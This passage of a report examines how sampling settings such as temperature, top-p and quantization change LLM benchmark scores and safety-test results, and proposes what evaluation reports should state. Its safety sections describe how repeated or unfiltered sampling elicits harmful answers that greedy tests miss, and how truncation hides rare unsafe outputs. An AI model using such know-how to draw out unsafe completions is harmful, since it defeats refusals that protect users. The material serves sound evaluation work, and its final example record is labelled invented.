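| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the retest found no significant gain. Of the models trained from this base model, only DeepScaleR made an improvement that Hochlehnert and colleagues accept as robust. It gained 8.3 points on AIME'24 and 8.0 on AIME'25, each more than three times its standard error. The AIME'25 result matters because running more seeds on AIME'24 could not have ruled out that its questions happened to favor the model.

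FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 but only 4.7 on AIME'25, and Hochlehnert and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of overfitting to the older test. The smaller gain is still 2.3 times its standard error from sampling, so the evidence for overfitting is less clear than they suggest.

Other training methods did better. Reinforcement learning clearly improved Qwen2.5 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, but usually did not raise their scores above those of Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. The exception was Open Reasoner Zero, which beat the instruction-tuned model on five of six tests (all six according to the paper's text, but its table shows a lower score on the Minerva test). Fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models also improved scores. OpenThinker, which was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on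 AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the original model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds for small tests and reporting the mean and standard deviation. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) samples more than this on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME problems, with eight answers per question under each of three seeds, or 24 in total. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 35.0%, 35.8% and 33.3% on AIME 2026 under the three seeds.

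*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that covers more than mathematics, does not set a temperature. It uses each provider's default and averages five runs. The stated reason is that all reasoning models prohibit temperature control. Many hosted models do, but open ones such as Qwen3 allow it.

### The chance that at least one answer is right

Evaluators often report pass@k as well as average accuracy. It is the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is correct, averaged over the questions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

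pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, p is unknown. The evaluator draws N answers, counts the c correct ones, and works out how often a random group of k would contain at least one of them. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give the formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@k matters most where a program can pick out the right answer, for example by running tests on code. Without such a check, a user with ten different answers may not know which one to trust.

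A higher temperature can lower single-answer accuracy and still raise pass@k. Suppose a test has one easy question and one hard question, and a higher temperature makes the model less reliable on the easy one but more likely to find an unusual approach to the hard one:

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average accuracy | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 54.8% |
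| Higher temperature | 70% | 10% | 40.0% | 82.6% |

Given ten attempts, the model almost always solves the easy question at least once at either temperature. Its chance of solving the hard question at least once rises to 9.6% at the lower temperature and 65.1% at the higher one.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found the same reversal with Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. At T = 0.3 its single-answer accuracy was 18.6%, compared with 14.3% at T = 1. Pass@3 was almost equal, at 25.4% and 25.6%. By pass@512, the higher temperature was far ahead, with 89.1% to 66.0%. (These scores leave out problems that the model almost never solved at any temperature.)

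Pass@k can be less stable than the average because it depends on rare successes. In the three AIME 2026 tests of Qwen3-1.7B, the average varied by only 2.5 points, but pass@8 rose from 53.3% to 56.7% to 66.7%.

### How the best temperature varies by question

To see how temperature affects individual questions, Orly and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM has multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, with the widest ranges running from 0.075 to 4.2.

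Orly and colleagues describe two typical patterns. At temperature zero, apart from rounding effects, a model always gives the same answer to a question, so its chance of success is either 1 or 0. As the temperature rises, a chance that starts at 1 only falls, while one that starts at 0 rises to a peak and then falls. Many questions of the second kind peak at a temperature just above zero, so a little randomness is enough to move the model off its wrong answer. Orly and colleagues report that very few questions broke these patterns. Their fitted curves are weaker evidence for the patterns, because the fitting method allows only one peak.

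The location of the peak differs between questions and models. On MATH-500, leaving out questions that peaked at or below 0.1, the average best temperature rose from 0.49 for the easiest questions to 0.70 for the hardest with Mistral 7B, but fell from 1.14 to 0.99 with Qwen3-8B. The best single temperature for the whole test also depends on the number of attempts:

| Model on MATH-500 | 1 attempt | 16 | 256 | 1,024 |
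|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

When a model gets k attempts at each question, temperature matters most for questions that it solves about once in k tries. It almost always solves much easier questions and almost never solves much harder ones, whatever the temperature. As k grows, the best temperature therefore depends on harder questions. Once Orly and colleagues had tuned a single temperature to the number of attempts, spreading the attempts over several temperatures improved results little.

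On Hi-ToM, the best temperature for Qwen3-8B was 2.5 even with one attempt, probably because of the test's design. Each question has 15 options, and Orly and colleagues kept only questions whose best success rate in a first round was below 30%. On a question where the model is confidently wrong, a near-random choice among 15 options does better. The grader also accepted the first valid option anywhere in the output, so an answer didn't have to be coherent to count.

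Average accuracy on AIME can hide differences between problems. Wu and colleagues ran four Qwen3 models on the 2024 and 2025 problems at 13 temperatures from 0 to 1.2, sampling 1,024 answers per problem at each temperature above zero. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but the model solved 18 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once at T = 0.6 and 22 across all temperatures combined.

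The combined figure comes from about 12 times as many answers, so Wu and colleagues also drew 13,312 answers at a temperature of 0.7 alone. Once GPT-5 had filtered out lucky guesses, the extra answers did not increase the number of problems solved. In this fairer comparison, combining temperatures solved two more problems than using 0.7 alone.

Their evidence about particular questions is weaker. In their example, Qwen3-4B solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9, and they conclude that the problem is solvable at 0.7 but not at 0.9. If the chance of solving it were the same at both temperatures, two successes would still both fall at the same temperature half the time.

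### Multiple choice, arithmetic and code

The best-known evidence that temperature doesn't affect accuracy comes from multiple-choice tests. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models a 100-question exam at temperatures from 0 to 1, with ten attempts per question. They also gave GPT-3.5 a 1,000-question version drawn from ten benchmarks. Temperature had no significant effect on overall accuracy in this range (p = 0.403 for the larger exam), but GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly above 1. They recommended temperature zero for problem solving.

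Two of the ten subjects, logic puzzles from the law-school admission test and SAT mathematics, did show significant differences. Renze and Guven attribute these to temperature zero, where a model tends to get a question right on all ten attempts or on none. Results on individual problems changed, but the averages stayed similar. Wu and colleagues later found the same pattern on AIME.

Their test was also poor at detecting small effects. It treated the scores at each temperature as if they came from different questions, so the large differences between easy and hard questions could hide a modest effect of temperature. The p-values suggest the test was unsuitable, since seven of the nine models had values above 0.95, and a suitable test would produce about one in twenty that high if temperature had no effect. The study is good evidence against a large effect on multiple-choice questions, but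 not against a change of two or three points.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with unfiltered sampling at T = 1 on a wider range of tasks. They averaged 32 runs on MMLU-Redux, a corrected multiple-choice test, and 128 on GSM8K and HumanEval. Each cell gives the greedy score and then the sampled average, in percent:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GSM8K | HumanEval |
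|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6 / 82.4 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.8 / 50.7 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.4 / 61.7 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 / 48.4 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 |

The multiple-choice gaps between sampling and greedy decoding are at most 3 points, with each method sometimes ahead, which is consistent with Renze and Guven's result. On code, sampling cut Llama-3-8B's score by almost half. On GSM8K, scores fell more for smaller models, with Qwen2-0.5B dropping from 31.7% to 14.3%. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges open-ended answers, sampling usually scored slightly higher than greedy decoding.

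The decoding method can also change which model ranks higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B scored higher than Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lower under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

Song and colleagues attribute the stability of the multiple-choice scores to the small number of possible answers. A program gives sampling many more chances to go wrong, and one bad token can make it fail every test. The task can't be the whole explanation, though, because models differ on the same test. These are single-answer scores from Orly and colleagues on LiveCodeBench, in percent:

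| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.4 | 38.9 | 40.2 | 21.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.8 | 18.1 | 14.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 56.3 |

Each model's scores cover a different selection of problems, so only comparisons within a row are fair. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0, GPT-OSS's score rose by almost 6 points, Mistral's fell by 3.5 and Qwen3-8B's barely changed.

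The two patterns that Orly and colleagues found for individual questions help to explain this. Raising the temperature makes a model less accurate on questions where its most likely answer is right, and more accurate on questions where that answer is wrong. The change in the average score depends on which effect is larger. If a model gives most of the probability to one token at nearly every step, as Qwen3-8B may do, its score changes little until the temperature is very high. This may also be why the small reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested did best at higher temperatures, while Song and colleagues' older models usually did best with greedy decoding. Hochlehnert and colleagues also kept top-p at 0.9 while they varied the temperature, which removed many of the unlikely tokens that Song and colleagues' unfiltered sampling allowed.

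## Refusals and rare outputs in safety tests

A common safety test sends a model harmful requests and reports the share of unsafe answers. That share depends on the sampler, as a mathematics score does. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, define the unsafe rate as

R = E[h(x, y)]

where x is a request from the test set and y is an answer drawn from the model. The value of h is 1 if a judge, usually another language model, finds the answer unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Temperature and truncation filters change which answers the sampler draws, so they change R. The result therefore belongs to a model with particular settings, requests and judge.

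Other settings also affect safety results. In tests by Latif and colleagues, turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-1.7B's unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% with the same weights. They also report how many requests got a final answer, because a missing answer is not a refusal. Without that figure, a reasoning model that often hits its length limit could look safer than it is.

A developer can design the sampler to protect refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a sampler that first generates a greedy answer. If that answer begins as a refusal, the sampler returns it. Otherwise, it starts again at a high temperature. Without the greedy check, the same weights at the same temperature can have a different refusal rate.

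### How often the decision changes

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures and no truncation filter. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests that got more than one label:

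| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

The last column is higher partly because it covers more answers. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five answers complies, and a 64% chance that at least one of 20 does. The shares of inconsistent decisions in two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies sampled the same number of answers per request.

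Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of inconsistent requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, and self-harm requests were the most stable.

The judge also added some noise, probably in part because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical greedy answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labeled the identical answers inconsistently for 9 of those requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened on only 1 of the 643 requests with identical answers. A safety report therefore has to consider the sampling settings of both the model and the judge.

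### Temperature and quantization together

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, asked whether a model that is safe at 16-bit precision with greedy decoding stays safe at lower precision and higher temperature. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They ran 161 of the 162 combinations and collected about 322,000 answers, or 2,000 per combination. Six models served as judges.

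Moving to 4 bits left the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeed) unchanged or lower for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature mainly affected how consistent the models' decisions were. For vulnerable models, DFR, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions, reached 53.0% at T = 1.0, even though the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in this average, as they do in accuracy scores.

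Prasad and Pal also checked whether quantization and temperature worsen each other's effects. Their index of the combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the combined damage was usually no more than the sum of the separate effects. They conclude that claims about safety at high temperatures should include stability over several samples as well as the average.

Studies disagree about what temperature does to the average:

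- *SafeChain* (2025) reports that reasoning models became less safe as temperature rose. One safety score for R1-7B fell from 30% to below 20% at T = 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made no significant difference.
- *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found more unsafe answers at higher temperatures, with smaller increases for higher top-p and top-k.
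- In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), going from T = 0 to T = 0.7 raised the harmfulness of Llama-based models but had no visible effect on Mistral-based ones.
- Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on about 90 prompts, with 20 to 100 answers per prompt at each temperature. Three models changed little between T = 0 and T = 0.8, while GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%.

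GPT-OSS-20B improved mostly because it produced less gibberish, which Broadwater counted as a failure. At T = 0, gibberish made up 6.1% of this model's answers. Harmful answers and other failures to refuse made up only 1.7%, too few to account for most of the five-point fall in its failure rate. High temperatures can also lower the unsafe rate as a side effect of reducing accuracy. Larsen found the least full compliance at T = 1.0 (3.0%) and suggests that some answers had become too incoherent to help anyone.

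The evidence on quantization is also mixed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites an audit by Kadadekar in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some compressed copies, but never by more than 3 in copies using one common llama.cpp format. In Kaya's own tests, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 adversarial prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. A copy in that llama.cpp format showed no such shift. Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit models are usually as safe as the originals, but these results show that a particular copy may not be.

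Kaya also shows that a single changed verdict means little. In a test with greedy decoding, where many replies were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, converting three models to 8-bit precision changed the label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests. The overall rates changed by about one percentage point or less, which could be due to chance.

### Why one greedy answer cannot estimate a rate

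When answers are sampled, each request has some probability of getting an unsafe answer, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls its elicitation probability. Greedy decoding gives one answer per request, which can't show whether that probability is zero, 2% or 30%. If 100 requests each have a 2% chance of an unsafe answer and the greedy answer to each is a refusal, the greedy test gives an unsafe rate of 0%, but sampling one answer per request would produce two unsafe answers on average.

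Repeating the greedy run doesn't show how the model behaves at T = 1.0. Greedy verdicts are repeatable, as Larsen found with Llama-3.1-8B. The label of one greedy answer matched the majority label of five greedy answers on 98.7% of requests, compared with 90.3% for the same check at T = 1.0. Small arithmetic differences do change some greedy answers between runs, but not with the probabilities that sampling would use.

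Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the gap. They gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests and compared one greedy answer with 10,000 samples at T = 1. These are the percentages of requests with at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
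| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The right-hand column shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not the percentage of answers that were harmful. Still, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the greedy test but are ten points apart after repeated sampling.

Judge errors matter much more when each request is sampled this many times. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. Olmo-3-7B's total was 17.9%, which suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on this model's answers, but some of the requests counted in the column may still be false alarms.

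A few samples can reveal a risk but not measure it precisely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a prompt with a safe greedy answer and 3 harmful answers among 16 samples. The estimated rate of harmful answers is 19%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 46%.

Rare answers matter because a popular service handles so many requests. If request i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in n requests is

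1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues therefore use the highest elicitation probabilities (the chance that a request produces a given kind of output) in a small test to forecast the highest in a larger one. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such a forecast applies only to the sampler used to measure the probabilities, because a truncation filter can reduce some probabilities to zero.

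### How truncation can hide a rare output

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model begins its answer to a request with a token that usually leads to an unsafe answer. At T = 1, the token has a probability of 0.02. The more probable tokens have a combined probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 excludes it. The evaluator draws 10,000 answers with these settings, and none begins with the token.

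The usual 95% upper bound after zero events in n trials is the rate q at which a run of zeros would have a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 answers, q is about 0.03%. That bound is valid for the filtered system, where the true rate is zero. Without truncation, about 200 of 10,000 answers would begin with the token, a true rate of 2%, which is almost 67 times the bound. More samples would make the mistake worse, because a million filtered answers would still contain no examples and would lower the bound to 0.0003%.

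Small changes in the settings bring the token back. Suppose that one token has the whole 0.96 and that two others have 0.01 each:

| Settings | Expected number in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 |
| T = 1, no filter | 200 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.97 | 204 |
| T = 1.2, top-p 0.95, temperature first | 382 |
| T = 1.2, top-p 0.95, truncation first | 0 |

Raising top-p from 0.95 to 0.97 increases the count from 0 to 204. At T = 1.2, the result depends on whether the framework applies temperature before or after the filter. Min-p at 0.05, a default in llama.cpp, would also remove the token at T = 1, because it would exclude tokens with probabilities below 0.048.

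The example concerns one token at one position, and the model could still reach an unsafe answer from another opening. But the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, as Kaya notes, so removing one opening can remove many of the answers an evaluator is looking for. The effect can also accumulate over a long answer, since the filter acts at every token.

An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can check the first token directly. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) weights the risk of each possible first token by its probability after temperature and top-p are applied. The paper's records cover only the 100 most probable tokens, which were too few to determine the exact top-p cutoff for 93 of 1,000 Qwen 3.8 profiles.

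Angell and colleagues give a temperature for the five models but no top-p or top-k. The Transformers library runs Llama-3.2-1B with a top-p of 0.9 unless the user changes it. If that filter was on, the 10,000 samples per request from that model could have missed some rare answers that unfiltered sampling would produce.

### Should tests match the deployed settings?

If a company hosts its own model, fixes the settings and always applies the filter, it has little need for the unfiltered rate. Its users can't draw a token that the sampler always removes, so testing a different configuration wouldn't measure the outputs they can get. Anthropic doesn't accept non-default temperatures for Claude Opus 4.7, so testers don't have to cover settings that users can't choose.

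Even a valid upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers can allow many failures. A bound of 0.03% is compatible with 300 unsafe answers in a million similar requests.

Open-weight models have no single deployment for a safety test to match. The default settings depend on the framework, and anyone who downloads the model can turn every filter off. A safeguard in the sampler, such as the one in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, protects only people who run that sampler. Many users also run compressed copies made by third parties, which the original developer may never have tested.

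A hosted service has the same problem if users control the settings. Testing only at a default top-p of 0.95 would miss the example token, but a user who set top-p to 1 could get it in 2% of answers.

Default sampling settings can also change after the test. If a company tests a model on a vLLM server that takes top-p 0.95 from the model's configuration file, then moves the product to an offline program that sets only the temperature, top-p returns to 1 and the safety result no longer applies to the product.

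Different settings can also complicate comparisons between models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 models through OpenRouter. Open models run at their developers' recommended settings, and closed models without a recommendation run at temperature zero. Each model keeps the same settings throughout, so its results can be compared fairly across test conditions. But a gap between an open model and a closed one could come partly from the difference between sampling and greedy decoding.

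Testing at T = 1 without filters is a useful addition because it leaves every token possible, but it is not a worst case. If an unsafe opening has a probability of 0.6, unfiltered sampling produces it 60% of the time and greedy decoding produces it every time. A filter also raises the probability of any unsafe token it keeps. An evaluator who doesn't know how people will run the model therefore needs results at several settings.

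The number of answers an evaluator can generate limits how thorough those tests can be. The 10,000-sample test by Angell and colleagues required 3.13 million answers per model at a single setting. They propose a statistical method that gives similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. For a hosted model, an outside evaluator may have to run a few samples per request at several settings and take many samples for only a small number of requests.

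## What an evaluation report should state about sampling

Readers who don't know the sampling settings used to produce a score can't reproduce it and may misread it. Researchers and public bodies have proposed several reporting standards, which differ widely in how thoroughly they cover these settings.

### What the proposals ask for

Masoudian and colleagues give the shortest list of what to report: the inference framework, its version and the complete generation configuration. The configuration is the hardest of these to report completely, and their own description of greedy decoding leaves out the repetition penalty.

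Pape and colleagues vary the list according to how much the evaluator controls. In January 2026 they counted 200 systems that run or serve language models. Users host 121 of these themselves, 51 are managed platforms, and 28 are routers, which pass requests to other services.

| Access | What Pape and colleagues want reported |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted | Framework and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, decoding settings, prompt template, relevant speed optimizations |
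| Managed platform | Provider, exact model identifier, date, all API settings, any model revision or system fingerprint the service returns |
| Router | Router and version, routing policy, the provider and model that handled each request (where available), whether retries or fallbacks were on |

They also recommend publishing the score for each question, so that others can compare two models on the same questions. Evaluators who host a model themselves should, where possible, release a container or a list of exact software versions. But a link to code can't replace a description in the paper, because of the 6,098 GitHub repositories in their survey, 460 had disappeared, were empty or contained only documentation.

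Government guidance is newer and less specific about the sampler. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and adoption as voluntary.

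*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. The guide tells evaluators to document and justify their temperature, top-p and top-k, and to report reasoning effort. It also tells them to record the model version, the provider, the version of the evaluation code and "all relevant protocol settings".

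The guide names only three sampler settings, so an evaluator could report all three and still omit a repetition penalty, min-p or the order in which filtering and temperature are applied. The phrase "all relevant protocol settings" arguably covers these, but the evaluator would have to know already that they matter. The guide also mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal tests, although sampling can change refusal rates too.

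The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has broader requirements. Its Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (results that hold outside the test) and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In practice, a developer would need to record the sampling settings to demonstrate reproducibility. On its web page *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators in similarly general terms to state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, datasets and protocols.

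*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for evaluation results. The format has a field for generation settings, but it isn't one of the six required top-level fields. Those six include the date the result was retrieved. The date of the evaluation is optional, although it matters more for a hosted model that can change without notice.

The format identifies each result by the evaluation's name, the model and the retrieval time. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the format, one reviewer asked whether runs of the same model with different settings would share an identifier, and was told that every run gets its own. Two runs at different temperatures therefore stay separate, but a reader needs the settings field to tell which is which. If the format made the effective temperature compulsory, software could reject any file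 that omitted it, which is an advantage over written guidance.

### Developers' own model reports

Companies usually publish a report, often called a system card, with a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how these reports present evaluation results, and developers can use the standard as a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge that someone could misuse.

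*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by Tom Reed and two co-authors, applies the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports published in spring 2025, so they don't represent the whole industry. Reed also helped write STREAM. The paper argues that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

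A developer could publish its sampler settings even when it has to withhold the prompts, though some companies may prefer to share such details privately. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts public benchmark results and a study's limitations in the public tier and reserves in-depth evaluation methods for trusted networks. That restriction is reasonable for test questions that could help someone make a weapon, but a temperature or top-p value reveals almost nothing of that kind.

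Safety reports also need to name the framework. Pape and colleagues found that changing only the framework moved a DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 percentage points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled the published AIME settings for 21 open models. Their list includes a temperature for 20 of the models and a top-p value for 18. It has no evaluation software for the four DeepSeek models, and no temperature, top-p, length limit or number of runs for MiniMath-R1. Two other models have 64 runs at temperature zero, where repeated answers can differ only through small arithmetic differences. Because most of these developers already report temperature, a standard that asked for little else would not improve their reports much.

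### Which settings to use

Reporting the settings doesn't settle which ones to choose. The main proposals differ partly because they answer different questions:

| Setting | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Do two frameworks get the same answers from the same weights? |
| Each model's best setting | How well can each model do after tuning? |
| The provider's recommendation | How well does a model do for someone who follows its developer's advice? |
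| The deployed setting | What do users of a particular product get? |

Masoudian and colleagues recommend greedy decoding for comparisons between frameworks because it is the only method without sampling noise. They are right for that purpose, but greedy decoding doesn't specify how to break ties. When two tokens tie for the highest logit, PyTorch, the library beneath Transformers, picks the one with the lower vocabulary index. Pape and colleagues found that LMDeploy broke ties arbitrarily, and that making it follow PyTorch's rule lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points.

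Greedy decoding is also a poor guide to how well some models can perform. Pape and colleagues used it in their main experiments but acknowledge that it can make some reasoning models, including that DeepSeek model, repeat themselves. A leaderboard that ran every model greedily would give these models lower scores because of a setting their developers advise against.

Hochlehnert and colleagues instead recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping those values on every task. This is fair to each model only if the tuning doesn't use the test questions. Otherwise, it biases scores upward, and the bias grows with the number of temperatures tried, so one of two equally good models can appear better. If the errors in their scores are independent across temperatures, with a standard error of 1.6 points at each, a team that reports the better of two temperatures will overstate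 its score by about 0.9 points on average, and a team that reports the best of 20 will overstate it by about 3.0. Keeping one setting for all tasks reduces this bias, because a lucky result on one test counts for less, but doesn't remove it.

The usual remedy is to tune on separate questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests setting aside two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the reported score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work badly on small tests. On AIME, 20 to 30% is six to nine problems, so each would count for at least 11 percentage points. For AIME, it is better to tune on earlier years' problems and report the score on the newest exam.

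Yang and colleagues use each provider's recommended settings instead of tuning them. This prevents evaluators from favoring a model by searching harder for its best temperature, though the developer may have done that search on the same benchmark. Recommendations also vary widely. La Rosa notes that Mistral recommends a temperature of 0.15 in its model cards, while Yang and colleagues used 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. A difference in scores between two such models is partly due to the different settings their developers recommend.

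Their table of settings is also incomplete for two Kimi models, because it gives a temperature but lists top-p and top-k as "default". A provider can change its defaults, so anyone repeating the test later might get different values. If the provider documents its default values, the report should state them and the date on which the evaluator looked them up.

The deployed setting is the right choice for a company that wants to know how its own product behaves, but it is less useful for comparing models.

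The International Network's guide resolves part of the dispute by separating grading from generation. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers the same way, but how far they standardize prompts and sampling settings should depend on the purpose of the test. Public leaderboards remain difficult because readers use one number for all four questions. A leaderboard could publish two scores for each model, one at common settings and one at the provider's recommended settings. If the two sets of scores ranked the models differently, readers would know that the ranking depended on the settings.

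### An example record

A report should list the settings the evaluator requested separately from those that took effect, because several layers of software can supply values. In the benchmark package lm-evaluation-harness, each task has default generation settings, which the evaluator's own settings override. The package can print the full configuration at the end of a run, but this option is off by default, according to its *evaluation config*. A vLLM server may then add values from the model's configuration file.

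Masoudian and colleagues read the default settings from the software itself rather than from its documentation. For Ollama they ran `ollama show --parameters`, and for Transformers they inspected the loaded model's generation configuration. An evaluator has to inspect the component that will handle the requests, since a vLLM server and an offline program can use different values.

The record below, including its scores, is invented. It covers two runs of MATH500, one with an open model on the evaluator's own vLLM server and one with a hosted model.

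| Field | Llama-3.2-1B, self-hosted | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Instruct version, with repository commit | Dated identifier; revision of the weights **not revealed** |
| Framework or route | vLLM 0.13.0, server | Developer's own API, no router; framework **not revealed** |
| Requested settings | T = 0.7 | T = 0.7 |
| Effective settings | T = 0.7; top-p 0.9 from the model's file; top-k and min-p off | **Not revealed**; copy of that day's documentation saved |
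| Order of steps | Penalties, temperature, top-p | **Not revealed** |
| Penalties | Repetition 1.0, presence 0, frequency 0 | None requested; effective values **not revealed** |
| Length limit | 2,048 new tokens | 16,384 new tokens, including thinking |
| Prompt | Final text saved, with template and special tokens | Request saved; any text the service adds **not revealed** |
| Seed | 1 to 5, one for each answer to a question | Not accepted |
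| Precision | bf16 | **Not revealed** |
| Hardware | One H100; batch invariance off | **Not revealed** |
| Samples | 500 questions, 5 answers each | 500 questions, 5 answers each |
| Date | January 14, 2026 | January 14 to 15, 2026 |
| Score and 95% interval | 24.8% (21.7 to 27.9) | 93.6% (91.7 to 95.5) |
| Capped outputs | 140 of 2,500, graded as they stood | 15 of 2,500, graded as they stood |

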